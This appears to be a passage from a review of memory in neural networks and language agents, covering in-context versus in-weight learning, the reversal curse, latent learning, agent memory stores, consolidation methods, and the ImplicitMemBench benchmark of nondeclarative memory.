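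A further experiment separated two effects of the order of examples. A person's most recent examples are in working memory and are also changing the brain's connections, so the two effects normally occur together. In a transformer, an experimenter can set the order of examples in the context separately from the order of weight training. On ordinary grids, blocked examples in context let the network generalise to new animals without forgetting the old ones, whichever order the weight training followed. With mixed examples in context, it generalised poorly, and it also forgot earlier animals if the weight training was blocked.

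### People and transformers with the same training

If a network's experience determines how it learns, the same might be true of people. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested this with 530 people and with small transformers. On each trial, people saw a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, plus a picture in the centre that matched one of those in the ring. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture. People could work out this rule or memorise which number went with each picture.

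The experimenters varied how often each picture came up:

frequency is proportional to 1 ÷ rank^α,

where the most common picture has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. With α at 0, all pictures are equally common. With α at 4, the most common one takes up about 92 percent of the trials.

Afterwards, one test used new pictures, so only the rule could help. Another used familiar pictures in the centre but not in the ring, so only memory could help. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

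| People's training | Correct using the rule | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| A few pictures dominate (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Transformers showed the same pattern as people, and the switch came at an α of about 1 in both. Hardly any individual learned both the rule and the pictures. But when half the trials came from a varied set and half from a repetitive one, about a third of the people and 62 percent of the transformers did well on both tests.

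People and transformers differed when all the varied trials came before or after all the repetitive ones. People who started with varied trials did better on the rule than those who started with repetitive ones, and both groups remembered the pictures equally well. Transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training, then lost it during the second. People and transformers therefore respond similarly to the mixture of experiences but not to their order, which the blocking experiments tested.

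The picture task also raises a problem for a comparison by Russin and colleagues, who liken learning in context to the explicit system in psychology and learning in weights to the implicit, procedural one. The comparison is reasonable for speed, flexibility and sensitivity to order. But someone who has memorised that the picture of a cat goes with 7 can presumably say so, which makes the memory declarative. In people, then, the counterpart of in-weight learning can be either declarative or procedural knowledge.

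### Disabling one kind of learning at a time

Most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, even if they have never compared the two. But if they hear that Ann is older than Ben, Cara is older than Dev, and Ben is older than Cara, they may need to work through the statements one at a time to see that Ann is older than Dev. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, used this difference to look for separate mechanisms inside a network.

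Comparing familiar things should get easier the further apart they are in the order. If people's sense of each item's position has a random error of one place, they would order two neighbours correctly about 76 percent of the time, and two items four places apart more than 99 percent of the time. Reasoning from new statements should get harder with distance, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, a chain of four is right only 81 percent of the time.

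In the experiments, forty people learned an order of seven items and then answered questions about it from memory. They were more accurate when the items were further apart in the order. When they had to reason about new items from statements on the screen, they were less accurate and slower for items further apart. Small transformers showed the same reversal in accuracy, as did 15 of 18 large language models. The language models answered questions from memory about facts such as countries' populations, and from context about the heights of invented people.

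Russin and colleagues then erased a pattern in each network's internal activity that tracked an item's position in the familiar order. This made answers from memory much worse but left step-by-step reasoning intact. Disabling two attention heads, small components that picked out the relevant statements in the context, impaired step-by-step reasoning but not answers from memory. Disabling 32 heads in the large language model Qwen3-32B gave similar results.

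This is a double dissociation, the pattern psychologists look for in patients, in a network that its designers had not divided into learning systems. The two abilities depend on different parts of the network, so "single system" isn't quite the right description either. Training produced these parts, and they work within the same layers. A double dissociation in patients could likewise reflect specialised parts of one general learner. The result also means that an agent can acquire separate mechanisms for memory and reasoning without a designer building a module for each.

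The two abilities also compete during learning. In a 2006 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues, people learned a set of ordered pairs after taking midazolam, a drug that briefly impairs explicit memory. They later did better than a comparison group on pairs they had not seen together. When Russin and colleagues disabled the context-reading heads during training, the networks likewise became better at answering questions about new pairs from memory and worse at reasoning in context. Both results fit the idea that success in context keeps a network from learning in its weights. However, the drug experiment had only 11 people per group.

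Information in the context can also contradict what a model has learned in its weights, for example by stating that trucks are larger than windmills. Russin and colleagues tested 110 combinations of language model and topic. In 81 of them, models that answered immediately were more accurate when the context agreed with the facts than when it reversed them. Letting the model reason in writing improved its answers to the reversed problems in 98 of the 110, which suggests that a model does not always follow the information in its context window straight away.

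### Facts that work in only one direction

Russin's experiments show how a network learns a task, while Lampinen and colleagues study what a network can later do with a single fact. Suppose a model's training text includes "Plato taught Aristotle" but never states this the other way round. Lampinen and colleagues consider two questions, each with and without the sentence in the model's context window.

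| Question | Sentence in context | Sentence only in past training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

A language model that has learned "A is B" in training can answer a question about A from memory. It can also answer the reverse question, about B, when the sentence is in its context, but it usually can't do so from memory. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. It is easy to miss in everyday use because common facts appear in training text in both directions.

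The failure occurs because a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. Training on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" makes the model more likely to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato taught". The model never has to produce "Plato" after a mention of Aristotle, so training doesn't adjust the weights to make that possible. The result resembles a production rule in ACT-R, which leads from A to B but not from B to A.

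Lampinen and colleagues see the failure to reverse learned facts as one sign that networks trained by correcting their errors mostly lack latent learning. The psychologists Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman used this term for the learning that lets a rat find food it passed when it wasn't hungry. Similarly, "Plato taught Aristotle" contains the answer to a question that nobody has asked yet.

### Four tests of latent learning

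To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks from scratch, so that they knew exactly what each one had encountered.

The codebook test used 4,096 codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. The training data contained a full definition of every code and many messages written in it. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The networks could reproduce these definitions from memory, and could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in context. But they scored close to zero when they had to encode those symbols from memory. This is almost the reverse of implicit learning, in which people can use knowledge they can't state.

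The reversal test used 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". Training included 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of their reversals, ample evidence that the relations were reversible. The networks still failed almost completely on the 200 reversals they had not seen.

Another test embedded facts about 1,100 entities in more natural text. Networks did fairly well as long as similar things had similar properties. For example, a network that has learned that birds have wings can extend this to eagles, even if its training text never mentions eagles' wings. Performance fell when the experimenters removed most of these clues. This suggests that learning in weights can generalise through resemblance, even when it can't reverse an individual fact.

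The maze test was closest to the experiments with rats. Agents moved through mazes and could see only the five-by-five area of squares centred on their own position. Each maze contained 20 objects. During training, the agents were sent to 15 of these objects. They often passed the other five but never had to go to them. Some agents learned by reinforcement in 3,072 mazes, and others learned to imitate the best routes in 100 mazes. Both kinds were much worse at finding those five objects than the 15 they had trained on.

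### Putting the experience back into context

Other networks were paired with a retrieval program in both training and testing. For each task, the program copied several past experiences into the context, including at least one that contained the needed information. For "Who taught Aristotle?", it would supply "Plato taught Aristotle", which turns the hard case in the table above into an easy one.

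With retrieval, the networks did very well on codebooks and reversals but gained less on the more natural text. In the mazes, they found the five neglected objects more often than before, though still much less often than their usual destinations. Using one remembered fact is easier than using a remembered walk to plan a new route.

Two checks support the idea that the content of the memories mattered. Irrelevant memories did not help on the reversal test, so the benefit did not come merely from having more text in context. Training an ordinary network on many more examples at a time did not help either.

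A relevant memory was not enough either. In the reversal experiment, one-eighth of the training documents showed a fact and its reversal together, which taught the network to reverse facts in context. Without such documents, the network with retrieval got only about 12 percent of the new reversals right. The corresponding figure in the codebook test was about 6 percent. Retrieval depends on the ability to learn in context, which Russin and colleagues produced through metalearning, so adding a memory store to a network that is poor at this may achieve little.

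Lampinen and colleagues call the retrieval program an oracle because it already had the information needed to pick a relevant memory. In the imitation version of the maze test, it supplied only relevant walks that started at or near the agent's current position. A real agent would have to find the right memory among thousands. That may be easy for "Who taught Aristotle?", since the question and the stored sentence share a name. It is harder when the useful memory is of an object the agent passed on the way to somewhere else and nothing in the record marks that object as important.

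The results therefore show that if the right experience returns to the context, a network that has learned to use its context can apply that experience in ways that its weights alone don't allow. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they sidestepped the problem of finding the right experience. Their comparison with the hippocampus is also limited, because hippocampal damage impairs latent learning in some animal experiments but not in others.

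This reason for an episodic store differs from the one in the original theory of complementary learning systems, where the store keeps new learning from interfering with old knowledge. Even a network that never forgot anything could benefit from looking up past experiences, because its weights might hold them in a form that suits only the original task.

### Training the weights to answer in reverse

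Besides using retrieval, a developer can remedy the problem by adding reversed sentences to the training text or changing what the network has to predict. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training in which the model fills in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. If the hidden word is "Plato", the model has to work backwards from "Aristotle". They applied this training to BERT, which was designed to fill gaps, and a modified form of it to Gemma 3, which predicts the next word. In the simplest test, they replaced each model with a small transformer trained from scratch.

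| Test of unseen reversals | Gap-filling model | Next-word model with hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Facts about fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Ordinary next-word training scored near zero. So did the new methods when the experimenters never hid the first name in a sentence, which confirms that a model learns to produce that name from the rest of the sentence only if its training includes that task. The gaps between the two columns are harder to interpret, because BERT and Gemma differ in size and design as well as in training.

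Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at the networks' internal activity. If a model had stored one fact that it could read in either direction, its activity for "Plato taught Aristotle" and "Aristotle was taught by Plato" should be closely related. They found little sign of this. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reversal, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference between these two from the difference between certain other pairs of facts. The models appear to have stored two separate entries. The classifier might have missed a more complicated link, but the finding suggests that such training lets a model answer one more kind of question without making the stored fact flexible in general.

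Other remedies may do better, and *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes one for models that predict the next word. Any fix made during training has an advantage over retrieval because the agent doesn't have to look anything up later. But a developer who adds reversals or other inferences to the training has to anticipate which ones will matter. That is easy for reversals, but much harder for all the uses an agent might later have for an object it once walked past.

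## Language agents with separate stores for facts, events and skills

A language agent is a language model with a program around it that saves information between calls and lets the model search the web, run code or take other actions. By 2023 many groups were building these agents, and each had its own names for the parts. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a common scheme called CoALA, with memory types taken from Soar and other cognitive architectures.

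### Four memories around a language model

In CoALA, working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as its goal, the latest message and anything it has just looked up. The agent's code builds each prompt from part of this material. Episodic memory stores the agent's past experiences, and semantic memory stores facts about the world and the agent. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights, which Sumers and colleagues call implicit, and the agent's code, which they call explicit.

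Sumers and colleagues sketch a shopping assistant that uses all four. The table follows it through one conversation, with invented details.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for boots like the last pair, one size larger | The message | Working memory: the request |
| The agent looks up the customer | Episodic memory: bought brown hiking boots, size 41, in March | Working memory: brown hiking boots, size 42 |
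| It searches the catalogue | Procedural memory: the search function. Semantic memory: the items for sale | Working memory: three possible pairs |
| The language model compares the pairs with the request | Working memory, using the model's weights | Working memory: the best match |
| The customer buys the boots and leaves | Working memory | Episodic memory: a summary of the visit |

Only episodic memory has changed by the end. The designers made the catalogue and the code read-only, because an assistant should not alter the shop's stock list or its own program. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than writing to the other stores, because a new routine can contain bugs or get around what the designers intended.

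Some agents write their own skills. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, sets itself a goal and writes a short program to achieve it. If the program fails, Voyager revises it and tries again. If it works, Voyager adds it to a skill library under a name such as "craftStoneSword". A later program for fighting zombies can then call "craftStoneSword" when the agent has no sword. Voyager explored more of the game and made more advanced tools with this library than without it. This result supports storing skills, but it does not show that they need a separate store.

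The stores are also less separate than the scheme suggests. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that Soar's design kept its memory types apart, whereas in a language agent a skill, a fact and an event are often the same kind of text entry with a different tag. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA names semantic and episodic memory without giving them different rules for updating. The distinction has little effect if both follow the same rules. An agent should replace a fact when better evidence arrives, but it can let the record of an event fade unless the event becomes part of a lasting pattern.

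### Do three stores work better than one?

The usual practical argument for separate stores is that one type of memory can crowd others out of search results when they share a store. Suppose an agent has saved 5,000 records of its actions and 50 facts about its user, and a search returns the 20 entries closest in meaning to a question. The action records can easily fill all 20 places. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) concludes from this that memory types need separate, linked stores.

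Patel and Patel (2025), in *ENGRAM*, tested the idea directly. For each message in a conversation, their system decides separately whether to write an episodic, a semantic and a procedural record. "I moved to Leeds in May" might produce an episodic record and a semantic one. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest records in each store, merges them, and passes at most 25 to the language model. They evaluated the system on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations with about 600 turns each, and had a second language model mark the answers.

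| What the model could consult | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three typed stores | 77.6% |
| The whole conversation | 72.6% |
| Two passages found by ordinary search, at the best passage length | 61.3% |
| One of the three typed stores alone | 55 to 67% |
| All records in one pooled store | 46.6% |

Patel and Patel attribute the 31-point gap between the typed stores and the pooled store to separating memories by type. But the pooled store also did worse than each typed store alone, and worse than an ordinary search of the conversation, which does not sort memories. Pooling should not have left it with less information than one of its parts, so something else about how it saved or ranked records probably lowered its score. The gap therefore likely overstates the benefit of separation.

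A later system, *EnSIMem* (2026), stores only episodes, indexed by the people and things they mention. It answered 96.6 percent of LoCoMo questions correctly, while searching by similarity alone gave 86.4 percent. Its score is much higher than the earlier system's, although the two are not directly comparable because the setups differ. Still, an agent evidently does not need three stores to do well on this benchmark. LoCoMo's questions cover only what people said, so the results cannot show whether a procedural store helps an agent carry out a task.

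A designer can solve the crowding problem by tagging entries and reserving some of the search results for each tag. This doesn't require a separate learning mechanism or any claim about the human brain.

### Rewriting notes between sessions

An agent with separate stores needs a way to move information between them. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), an agent handles hundreds of product returns and records each one as an episode. From these episodes it might derive a general rule that customers who received damaged goods within the past week qualify for a fast replacement. Developers usually write such rules by hand or have a language model summarise the records periodically, and both methods are fragile.

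Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model to do this summarising. They cite complementary learning systems as a reason to separate fast recording from slow consolidation, but say they are not making a biological claim about language models. After each session, one language model writes short notes, tagged as facts or procedures, with links to the session's full record. A second model, the consolidator, runs every eight or ten sessions in two of the three benchmarks. It collects the new notes and any older ones the agent has recently used, and can open the linked records to check details. It then writes a new set of notes that replaces all the notes it collected, so anything it leaves out disappears from the agent's active memory.

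The consolidator learned by reinforcement. Its reward was

reward = success + α × (success − average success with some notes hidden),

where "success" is how well a separate, unchanging agent does its tasks using the new notes. Suppose the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time with all the notes and 50 percent with some hidden. With α at 0.5, the reward is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.65. If the notes repeat one another, hiding a few makes no difference and the reward stays at 0.60. If a note is misleading, hiding it raises success and the reward falls. The consolidator therefore earns most by writing notes that are useful and don't overlap.

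Ye and colleagues tested the system on text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and websites (WebArena). They trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld.

| Benchmark | No memory | Best rival | Untrained consolidator | Auto-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 28.7% | 34.1% | 31.4% | 41.1% |
| ALFWorld | 30.8% | 58.4% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| WebArena | 44.6% | 52.0% | 46.6% | 52.3% |

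Auto-Dreamer has a large lead only on ScienceWorld, the benchmark used to train it. On ALFWorld, its main advantage is shorter notes, at about 11,000 tokens compared with 63,000 for its closest rival. On WebArena, one rival came within 0.3 points of its score with notes of about the same length.

One ScienceWorld task shows how rewriting can help. The agent had to put a living thing in a red box in the kitchen. Its original notes contained instructions to use a blue box in the living room or a green one in the bathroom. These had been right for earlier tasks, but the agent failed with them here. The rewritten notes contained an instruction to use whichever box the task named and a suggestion to look for living things outdoors or in the greenhouse. With these, the agent carried a cherry tree from the greenhouse to the red box.

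The same tendency to generalise did harm in a household task where the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp. The trained consolidator had replaced notes about where things were with general advice on examining objects, so the agent kept searching the wrong desk. The full record still existed, but only the consolidator could open it. Lampinen and colleagues found that looking up the original experience helps in this kind of situation, which suggests that an agent should keep its episodes as well as the lessons drawn from them.

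*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) supports that suggestion. In its experiments, agents that could choose to keep, delete or consolidate their episodes mostly kept them, and did better than agents that had to consolidate.

Repeated rewriting can also turn a mistake into an established fact. In *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its notes each night within a size limit. Afterwards it answered 76 percent of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14 percent when its memory held only the most recent messages that fitted. That baseline is weak, since an agent that could search all the old messages would probably have done much better. Zou then corrupted 40 percent of the messages before each rewrite. Passages from *Moby-Dick* did little damage, because the model left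 them out as irrelevant, but plausible wrong details lowered the score to 60 percent. When one message gave the right answer and another gave a false version, the agent was right only 40 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent without corruption.

Ye and colleagues' ablations test the consolidator, its reward and how often it runs, but not the tags. Auto-Dreamer stores facts and procedures in one collection and searches them with one method, so its success is evidence for separating fast note-taking from slow revision, but provides little evidence about whether to separate facts from skills.

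### Moving knowledge into the weights

Auto-Dreamer does not change the acting agent's weights. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) instead try to transfer what a model has learned in context into its weights. They compare existing models to people with amnesia, with the context window as the present and the weights as the distant past. The comparison understates the models' impairment, because H.M. could still learn mirror drawing despite his amnesia, whereas a model with fixed weights cannot acquire a skill through practice unless something saves a record of the practice.

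Their design gives the network several blocks of weights that update at different rates. Before a fast block changes, and possibly loses recent knowledge, the training program does the following:

1. It works out the fast block's new weights but does not yet apply them.
2. It adds a small set of extra weights to a slower block.
3. It trains only those extra weights, until the model with the new fast block gives nearly the same outputs as the old model did.
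4. It applies the change and clears the extra weights that earlier rounds had added to the fast block.

This method protects old knowledge by freezing the old weights and adding new ones to store new knowledge, so the network grows. Replay instead mixes old knowledge with new examples.

In a second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes its own practice material about what it has just read. The program trains separate copies of the model on different pieces of this material and rewards the model for the pieces that improve a copy's performance. This extends an earlier method, SEAL. To test this extension, they had models learn from short passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages again.

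| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Fine-tuning without dreaming taught the models almost nothing they could use to answer questions. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that training on a text mostly teaches a network to reproduce it. Training on practice material that restates the facts in other ways works much better and accounts for most of the improvement. The sleep method adds only 1.1 to 3.0 points to SEAL's scores.

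The experiment's closest test of separate stores is its comparison of two and four levels. Four levels did better by 0.8 and 1.9 points. The test with 200 passages had 974 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the benefit may be small or absent. The levels also differ in how often they change, not in whether they hold facts, events or skills.

Sleep solved 80 percent of a set of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 72.5 percent for SEAL and none for learning from examples in context. However, the test had only eight tasks, and the researchers had first removed tasks that the model could not solve under standard settings. In a second test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in their training data. Models that relied on context alone did much worse after learning both languages in turn than after learning either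 one separately. A version of Sleep with three stages of consolidation did almost as well after learning both as after learning one.

### Is a skill file procedural memory?

Many agents now keep skills in files. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, describe a skill as a package of instructions, with a short description of when to use it and which tools it needs. The agent first sees only the description and loads the rest when a task requires it. Badhe and colleagues call these files the agent's procedural memory.

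Skill files are declarative by Squire's criterion, since an agent can quote one word for word. An agent can also acquire one in a single step, and a person can read the file and correct a line. The nearest human equivalent is remembering a recipe, which is different from being a practised cook. Patel and Patel cite Cohen and Squire for a procedural store that "retains instructions or workflows", but instructions are what amnesic patients such as E.P. forget between sessions. In ACT-R, too, a skill file would correspond to the beginner's stored instructions, before practice compiles them into rules.

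Voyager's skills are a partial exception. They are executable programs, like SHRDLU's routines, so they match procedural memory in format. Unlike procedural memory, however, they are reportable, because the language model wrote them and can read them.

The label makes more sense as Sun uses it in the later version of CLARION, which has explicit procedures. Sumers and colleagues use it the same way when they call code explicit procedural memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026) treats the psychological terms as vocabulary for designers and warns against reading them as evidence that an agent's memory works like a person's. Researchers also apply the terms inconsistently. Sumers and colleagues class a model's weights as procedural memory, while Badhe and colleagues class them as semantic memory. Weights help a model both recall that Paris is the capital of France and write a working program, so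 neither label alone covers them.

### Readable skills or trained ones

A designer still has to decide whether skills should stay in files. Leung, Shen and Ye argue in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) that at least some should, because people can then inspect, combine and change them. They favour a graph that lists what each goal requires. In Minecraft, for example, a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and the pickaxe requires iron ingots, which require ore, a furnace and fuel. If the agent fails because it has no pickaxe, it can look up that branch and repair the plan without starting again. A person can check the same branch for a missing step.

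A language model built such a graph, with 703 goals, from wiki pages and the game's recipe files. Agents using Llama 3.2-Vision and the graph completed 72.3 percent of the tasks that involved gold and 66.1 percent of those that involved diamonds. No rival method exceeded 7.5 percent on gold or 11.5 percent on diamond tasks with either of the two language models tested.

These differences are large, but they come from one game whose fixed recipes suit a graph of requirements unusually well. The competing systems that Leung and colleagues describe retrieved information in other forms or retrieved none, so the results do not show how the graph would compare with training the same recipes into the weights. Leung and colleagues say that their wider comparison of explicit and trained skills is based on what they expect, not on what they measured. They also warn that a readable plan can mislead.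 If the model wrongly marks a step as done, someone inspecting the plan could believe that the step had happened.

Their broader premise that language models are unreliable at long tasks without such a structure relies largely on tests from 2023. In *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, says that agents can now run for almost a full day at a time. The stronger reason for explicit skills is that procedures change. Badhe and colleagues note that a company's tools and conventions can change faster than anyone can retrain a model, while editing a file takes a minute.

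The main advantages of storing knowledge in a model's weights are speed and access. An agent that uses skill files has to find, load and process the right file each time, and it gains nothing from a file that its search misses. Knowledge in the weights needs no search. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can process text before it is asked about it. When its context window fills up, the model goes over the contents several times, stores the result in a set of quickly changing weights, and clears the window. It then answers questions about the cleared material in a single pass. More passes beforehand improved the answers, especially on questions that needed many steps of reasoning, without increasing the time needed to answer.

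The drawback is that nobody can open those weights and correct one step. An agent could train on a skill it uses every day and keep the file as a reference. People do something similar when they practise from written instructions and keep them. Badhe and colleagues list one system, Skill0, that moves skills from context into the model.

### What deployed agents use

Products mostly store an agent's memories as text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, begins every session with an empty context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways of carrying knowledge over, neither of which changes the model's weights. Users write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps its own notes on corrections and preferences. The program loads the instructions at the start of each session, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes. Anthropic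 says Claude treats both as context, not enforced settings, so a written rule does not guarantee the behaviour.

Products have also begun to consolidate memory between sessions. Mahes announced a feature called Dreaming as a research preview for developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform. According to ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026), separate agents review batches of past sessions, look for patterns and propose changes to the stored memory. Dreaming is closer to Auto-Dreamer than to Behrouz and colleagues' sleep because it changes stored text.

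The categories in these products draw little on Squire's. FreeAcademy's *Memory and Auto-Memory*, a course on Claude Code, lists four types of note: feedback from the user, discoveries about the project, the user's preferences, and references to documents. A command for building the software goes under feedback if the user supplied it as a correction, even though it describes how to do something. Other developers divide memory by how long it lasts and who shares it. AAIF's *Agent memory* reports that LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the state of a single conversation separately from information shared across conversations.

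## A benchmark of nondeclarative memory in language models

Notes and skill files help an agent only when it looks them up. A person who has burned a hand on a stove avoids the stove next time without looking anything up. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models adapt in a similar way. It covers three branches of Squire's taxonomy: procedural memory, priming and classical conditioning. It leaves out habituation and sensitization as less relevant to agents' decisions.

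The main reason given for the new benchmark is that existing ones test memory by asking for a fact, so the question tells the model what to look for. But an assistant that has seen a tool fail needs to avoid that tool without being asked about the failure.

### A lesson, a distraction and a test

The benchmark has 300 items, 100 for each kind of memory. Each item is a conversation of about 500 tokens with a lesson, some unrelated or misleading exchanges, and a test. Only the model's first response to the test counts. Qin and colleagues compare this to testing people under time pressure, when reflexes show what they have absorbed.

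In one procedural item, the lesson is that a command called copy_file takes the destination before the source, the reverse of the usual order. The conversation then turns to other file tasks, such as sorting a log and counting lines. Finally, the user asks how to copy a picture to a backup folder, and the model passes if it puts the destination first. Another item introduces an invented operation, a Ω b = 2a + b², so 3 Ω 2 is 10.

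In one conditioning item, a user asks three times for a web address using http, and each request brings a warning about an insecure protocol. A request for an https address succeeds. After questions about the capital of France and cooking spaghetti, the user asks for a web address without naming a protocol. The model passes if it uses https or warns about http. This item is closer to operant conditioning, in which the learner's own action brings the outcome, than to classical conditioning, in which the puff of air follows the tone whatever the learner does.

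Priming items come in matched pairs. In one pair, one conversation contains a vivid paragraph about a volcanic eruption, and the other a dry one about the Dewey Decimal system for library books. Both then continue with the same technical note on colour printing and the same request for three code names for a data compression program. GPT-4o-mini compares the two sets of names and rates the volcano paragraph's influence from 0 to 100. A name such as "Basalt" would count as a sign of influence.

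### Scores of 17 models

The first two columns below give the percentage of items passed, the third gives the average priming rating, and the last is the mean of all three.

| Model | Procedural | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 50.3 |
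| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| Range of all 17 models | 46.7–76.7 | 35.7–69.7 | 42.7–52.0 | 43.5–65.3 |

All 17 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the published ranking includes none from 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Qin and colleagues emphasise that no model exceeded 66 percent overall, but the priming scale lowers that figure. A model that passed every procedural and conditioning item and matched the best priming rating any model received, 52, would score 84 percent. On the procedural and conditioning items alone, DeepSeek-R1 averages 73 percent.

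The largest contrast is among the conditioning tasks. Models averaged 17.6 percent on tasks that required them to hold back a response and 75.0 percent on tasks that required a preference for one option over another. For example, they learned to avoid jargon only 4 percent of the time, but learned to prefer a particular directory 72 percent of the time. Qin and colleagues suggest that models learn well from positive feedback and poorly from negative feedback.

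The tasks do not separate the two kinds of feedback cleanly, because errors also teach the model which directory or file type to use. A simpler explanation is that some of the desired responses are close to what models already do. Many models would probably offer an https address without the lesson, whereas avoiding technical terms differs from their usual output. In the items about keeping answers brief, the data preparation instructions allow the test request to include "short answer only". Several models scored 97 percent or more on these items, but they could have done so by following that request. Qin and colleagues describe matched controls only for priming, so readers cannot tell how much of a conditioning score comes from the lesson.

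### What the judge and the human baseline measure

Programs checked only 18 of the 300 items, all of them procedural, and GPT-4o-mini judged the rest. When Qin and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top 11 places and the bottom two stayed the same, so bias in one judge is unlikely to have decided the ranking. The repeat did not test the scoring instructions, because both judges used the same ones.

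Those instructions matter most for priming. The judge is told the theme and which answer followed it, which could bias it towards finding volcano references in that answer. The result would be more reliable if a blind judge had to guess which set of names came after the volcano paragraph. The instructions also tell the judge to use the middle of a scoring band by default and round down to the nearest five. A "strong" influence, from 45 to 60, therefore scores 50 by default, which may partly explain why all the models scored so close together.

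It is also unclear whether a higher priming score is better. A user who wants a name for a compression program may not want one influenced by earlier text about lava. Models with higher priming scores broke the tasks' format rules more often, with a correlation of 0.63, yet the benchmark counts stronger priming as better performance.

The human baseline comes from five doctoral students in computer science, who each scored 100 percent on all three parts. Two other doctoral students marked their answers and never disagreed. A perfect priming score is hard to reconcile with the scale, whose highest band ends at 95 and yields 85 by default. It is also unlike human priming, which is usually a modest shift in people's responses. The perfect scores on the other two parts show that the students could follow the lessons, but not that they did so without thinking about them. Qin and colleagues do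 not report whether the students could scroll back.

### Adding a memory store

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the kinds of memory store that agents use would improve scores. They compared three systems with their underlying language models. In a further test with a system called Mem0, they stored the essential information by hand: the rule, the theme, or the pairing of cue and outcome. Each cell shows the score without the added memory, then with it.

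| Model and added memory | Procedural | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEM1 | 50.7 → 27.0 | 35.7 → 63.0 | 44.1 → 34.2 | 43.5 → 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MemAgent | 51.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 22.0 | 32.1 → 32.9 | 34.4 → 38.3 |
| Yi-34B, MemGPT | 50.0 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 25.0 | 30.7 → 34.7 | 32.2 → 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Mem0 by hand | 76.3 → 77.0 | 69.7 → 70.0 | 49.9 → 75.4 | 65.3 → 74.1 |
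| Qwen2.5-7B, Mem0 by hand | 50.7 → 62.0 | 35.7 → 76.0 | 44.1 → 30.0 | 43.5 → 56.0 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that implicit memory is more than retrieving the right stored content, though the uneven results also fit other explanations. DeepSeek-R1 may have gained nothing on the first two parts because it could already read the lesson in the conversation, so a second copy added little. The weaker Qwen model, whose conditioning score more than doubled, may have overlooked the lesson and benefited from a reminder. DeepSeek-R1's jump in priming probably has a similar cause, since a model that has just received a note about volcanoes has an explicit reason to mention them.

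A stored rule can also fail because the search never finds it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that isolates this problem. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, 38 chat sessions later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the request does not resemble the allergy note, so a search for similar text misses the note.

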